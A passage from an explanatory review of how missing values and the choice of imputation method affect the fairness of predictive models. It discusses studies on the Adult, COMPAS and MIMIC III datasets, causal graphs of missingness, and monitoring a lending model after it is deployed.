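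People who leave real blanks may differ from everyone else. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared the recorded outcomes of rows with and without real blanks. The table shows the gap between groups in the share of people with the favourable outcome, which is a high income in Adult and no new crime in COMPAS.

| | Rows with blanks | Rows without blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, by race | 3.6 points | 10.4 points |
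| Adult, by sex | 11.2 points | 19.9 points |
| COMPAS, by race | 7.2 points | 9.2 points |
| COMPAS, by sex | 2.4 points | 11.9 points |

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call the rows with blanks "fairer" and argue that developers should keep them. Arif Khan and colleagues object that fairness is a property of a model's decisions, not of rows of data. Bhatti and colleagues add that the gap between groups may be smaller because the favourable outcome is rarer among people with blanks. For example, if 30% of one group and 20% of another have high incomes, the gap is 10 points. If the figures are 9% and 6%, the ratio is the same but the gap is three points. Only 314 people in COMPAS have blanks, so much of the difference there could be due to chance.

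Even so, the table shows that deleting rows can change the apparent size of the gap between groups. Many developers delete rows without noticing. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reported in 2019 that two popular fairness toolkits automatically deleted incomplete rows and a third deleted incomplete columns.

### Three graphs of missing medical tests

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, came closest to the procedure at the start of this section, because they drew a causal graph for each kind of damage. Each graph describes a reason why a test result X₂ might be missing from a patient's record:

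- Limited access: some groups see doctors less often, so an arrow runs from the group to the missingness indicator.
- Guidelines: doctors order the test only if another recorded measurement X₁ is in a certain range, so the arrow comes from X₁. Guidelines based on men's symptoms, such as chest pain in heart failure, may miss women who feel tired instead.
- Confirmation bias: doctors order the test only if they expect an unusual result, so the arrow comes from X₂ itself.

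If group membership is recorded and no hidden cause interferes, the first two are MAR and the third is MNAR.

Jeanselme and colleagues proved that imputing each group's own average can be worse for a disadvantaged group than imputing the population average. Suppose doctors mostly weigh patients who look underweight, so the missing weights are MNAR. Recorded weights average 55 kg in the disadvantaged group and 68 kg in the whole population, but the group's unweighed members average 64 kg. The group average is then 9 kg too low for those members, while the population average is only 4 kg too high.

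They then simulated 101,000 patients, 1,000 of them from a disadvantaged group in which the disease showed itself differently. The imputer that gave the smallest gap in AUC between the groups was different for each graph:

- Limited access: each group's own average.
- Guidelines: chained equations that ignored group membership.
- Confirmation bias: chained equations that used group membership, with missingness indicators as extra features.

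All the imputers had similar AUCs for the whole population, because the disadvantaged group was only 1% of it. But under limited access, imputing group averages instead of population averages changed the disadvantaged group's AUC by more than 0.1.

The researchers also used real intensive-care records of 36,296 patients from the MIMIC III database, with up to 67 laboratory tests each. A model predicted which patients would die within the next week, and the researchers assumed that a hospital could give priority care to the 30% at highest risk. Overall performance was almost the same whether they filled in missing values with population averages (AUC 0.745) or with averages by ethnicity (0.744). But with population averages, the model missed a smaller share of high-risk Black patients than of other high-risk patients, and with averages by ethnicity, it missed a larger share. Comparing only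 overall performance would not have revealed this difference.

The fairest imputer also depended on which groups the researchers compared. Chained equations with group membership and missingness indicators gave the smallest AUC gap between ethnic groups but the largest between types of insurance. Because the values were already missing from the data, nobody knows which of the three graphs applies, and probably all three do to some extent.

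### Why the studies disagree

Three further studies from 2021 and 2022 add to the apparent confusion. Bhatti and colleagues describe all three:

- Zhang and Long tested seven imputers on one data set. They found that a model's fairness was linked to the missingness mechanism, and that imputers served the groups less equally when more data were missing or the groups differed more in size.
- Wang and Singh reweighted data with blanks in one categorical column. Their method improved fairness most under MNAR and hardly at all under MCAR.
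- Caton and colleagues deleted 1–10% of values at random from three data sets. They found that the effect of an imputer on fairness depended on the type of classifier.

| | How the blanks arose | Effect of the mechanism on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Arif Khan and colleagues | Designed, 30%, also in test data | Small, unless it changed after training |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Designed, 50%, none in test data | Small, except for sex on Adult |
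| Jeanselme and colleagues | Simulated from three graphs, and real | Large for a small group |
| Zhang and Long | Created in numerical columns | Present |
| Wang and Singh | Created in one categorical column | Present |
| Caton and colleagues | Deleted purely at random | Not tested |
| Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | Real | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Arif Khan and colleagues and Bhatti and colleagues mostly damaged a few columns of ordinary data sets, where other columns may carry similar information. If so, the mechanism makes little difference to the final model. Jeanselme and colleagues simulated only two features, and in a tiny group whose disease looked different, so little other information could make up for a badly imputed value. Wang and Singh measured how much their repair improved fairness, and a repair can improve fairness more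 when the damage is worse. Caton and colleagues used only one mechanism, so they could not have found an effect of changing it.

Several studies found that the type of classifier matters at least as much as the imputer, and that no imputer is the fairest in every setting.

None of these five studies shows whether a causal graph leads to a fairer choice of imputer. Neither Shades-of-Null nor Bhatti and colleagues tested an imputer chosen from a graph. Jeanselme and colleagues drew graphs but applied the same standard imputers under each one. Zhang and Long tested seven standard imputers, and Salvador and colleagues compared standard imputers with their own. A bank could test this on its own data by adding two more methods to its damage test: one that imputes from the variables its graph selects, and one that uses every column. If the first is no fairer than the second under any plausible graph,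 the extra work of choosing predictors may not be worthwhile.

### What simulated damage cannot show

Assuming the graph is right, a damage test shows whether a repair works. It can't check that assumption, because the same graph determines both the damage and the repair. If family help influenced who got a loan and the graph leaves it out, the simulated selection will also leave it out, and the repair will look better than it is.

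The data treated as complete may also be a selected sample. Bhatti and colleagues first removed 3,620 people with blanks from the Adult dataset, and those people's outcomes differ less by race and sex than everyone else's. A bank that uses only fully completed forms has the same problem. Arif Khan and colleagues assume that artificial blanks make existing errors worse, so the true loss of performance would be larger than the measured loss. That is plausible for accuracy but less so for fairness, because two errors can change the gap between groups in opposite directions.

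The same limits apply to the earlier experiments in which Goel and colleagues and Zhu and Sabri deleted whole rows.

The hospital study avoids some of these problems because its missing values are real. But the researchers trained the model on past records and only imagined how a hospital would use it, so the study doesn't test a deployed system. People may react to a model once it is in use. Applicants may learn which fields they benefit from leaving blank, and staff may start recording things they used to skip.

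A bank can test for this by running the model alongside its officers for some months before letting it decide anything. Meanwhile, it can record how often each group leaves each box blank, follow up a random sample of the blanks, and compare the model's error rates across groups using loans the bank approved at random. According to Jeanselme and colleagues, how to use the results depends on whether the blanks will keep arising as before. If they will, the bank can choose the imputer whose model has the best balance of accuracy and fairness. If data collection is going to improve, the differences between imputers instead show how uncertain the bank should be about its model's fairness.

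Monitoring has to continue after launch. If the share of women who leave the box blank falls from 40% to 15% after a change to the form, the bank should rerun the damage test at the new rates. It should also follow up another sample of blanks, because the reasons for leaving the box empty can change even if the rates stay the same.
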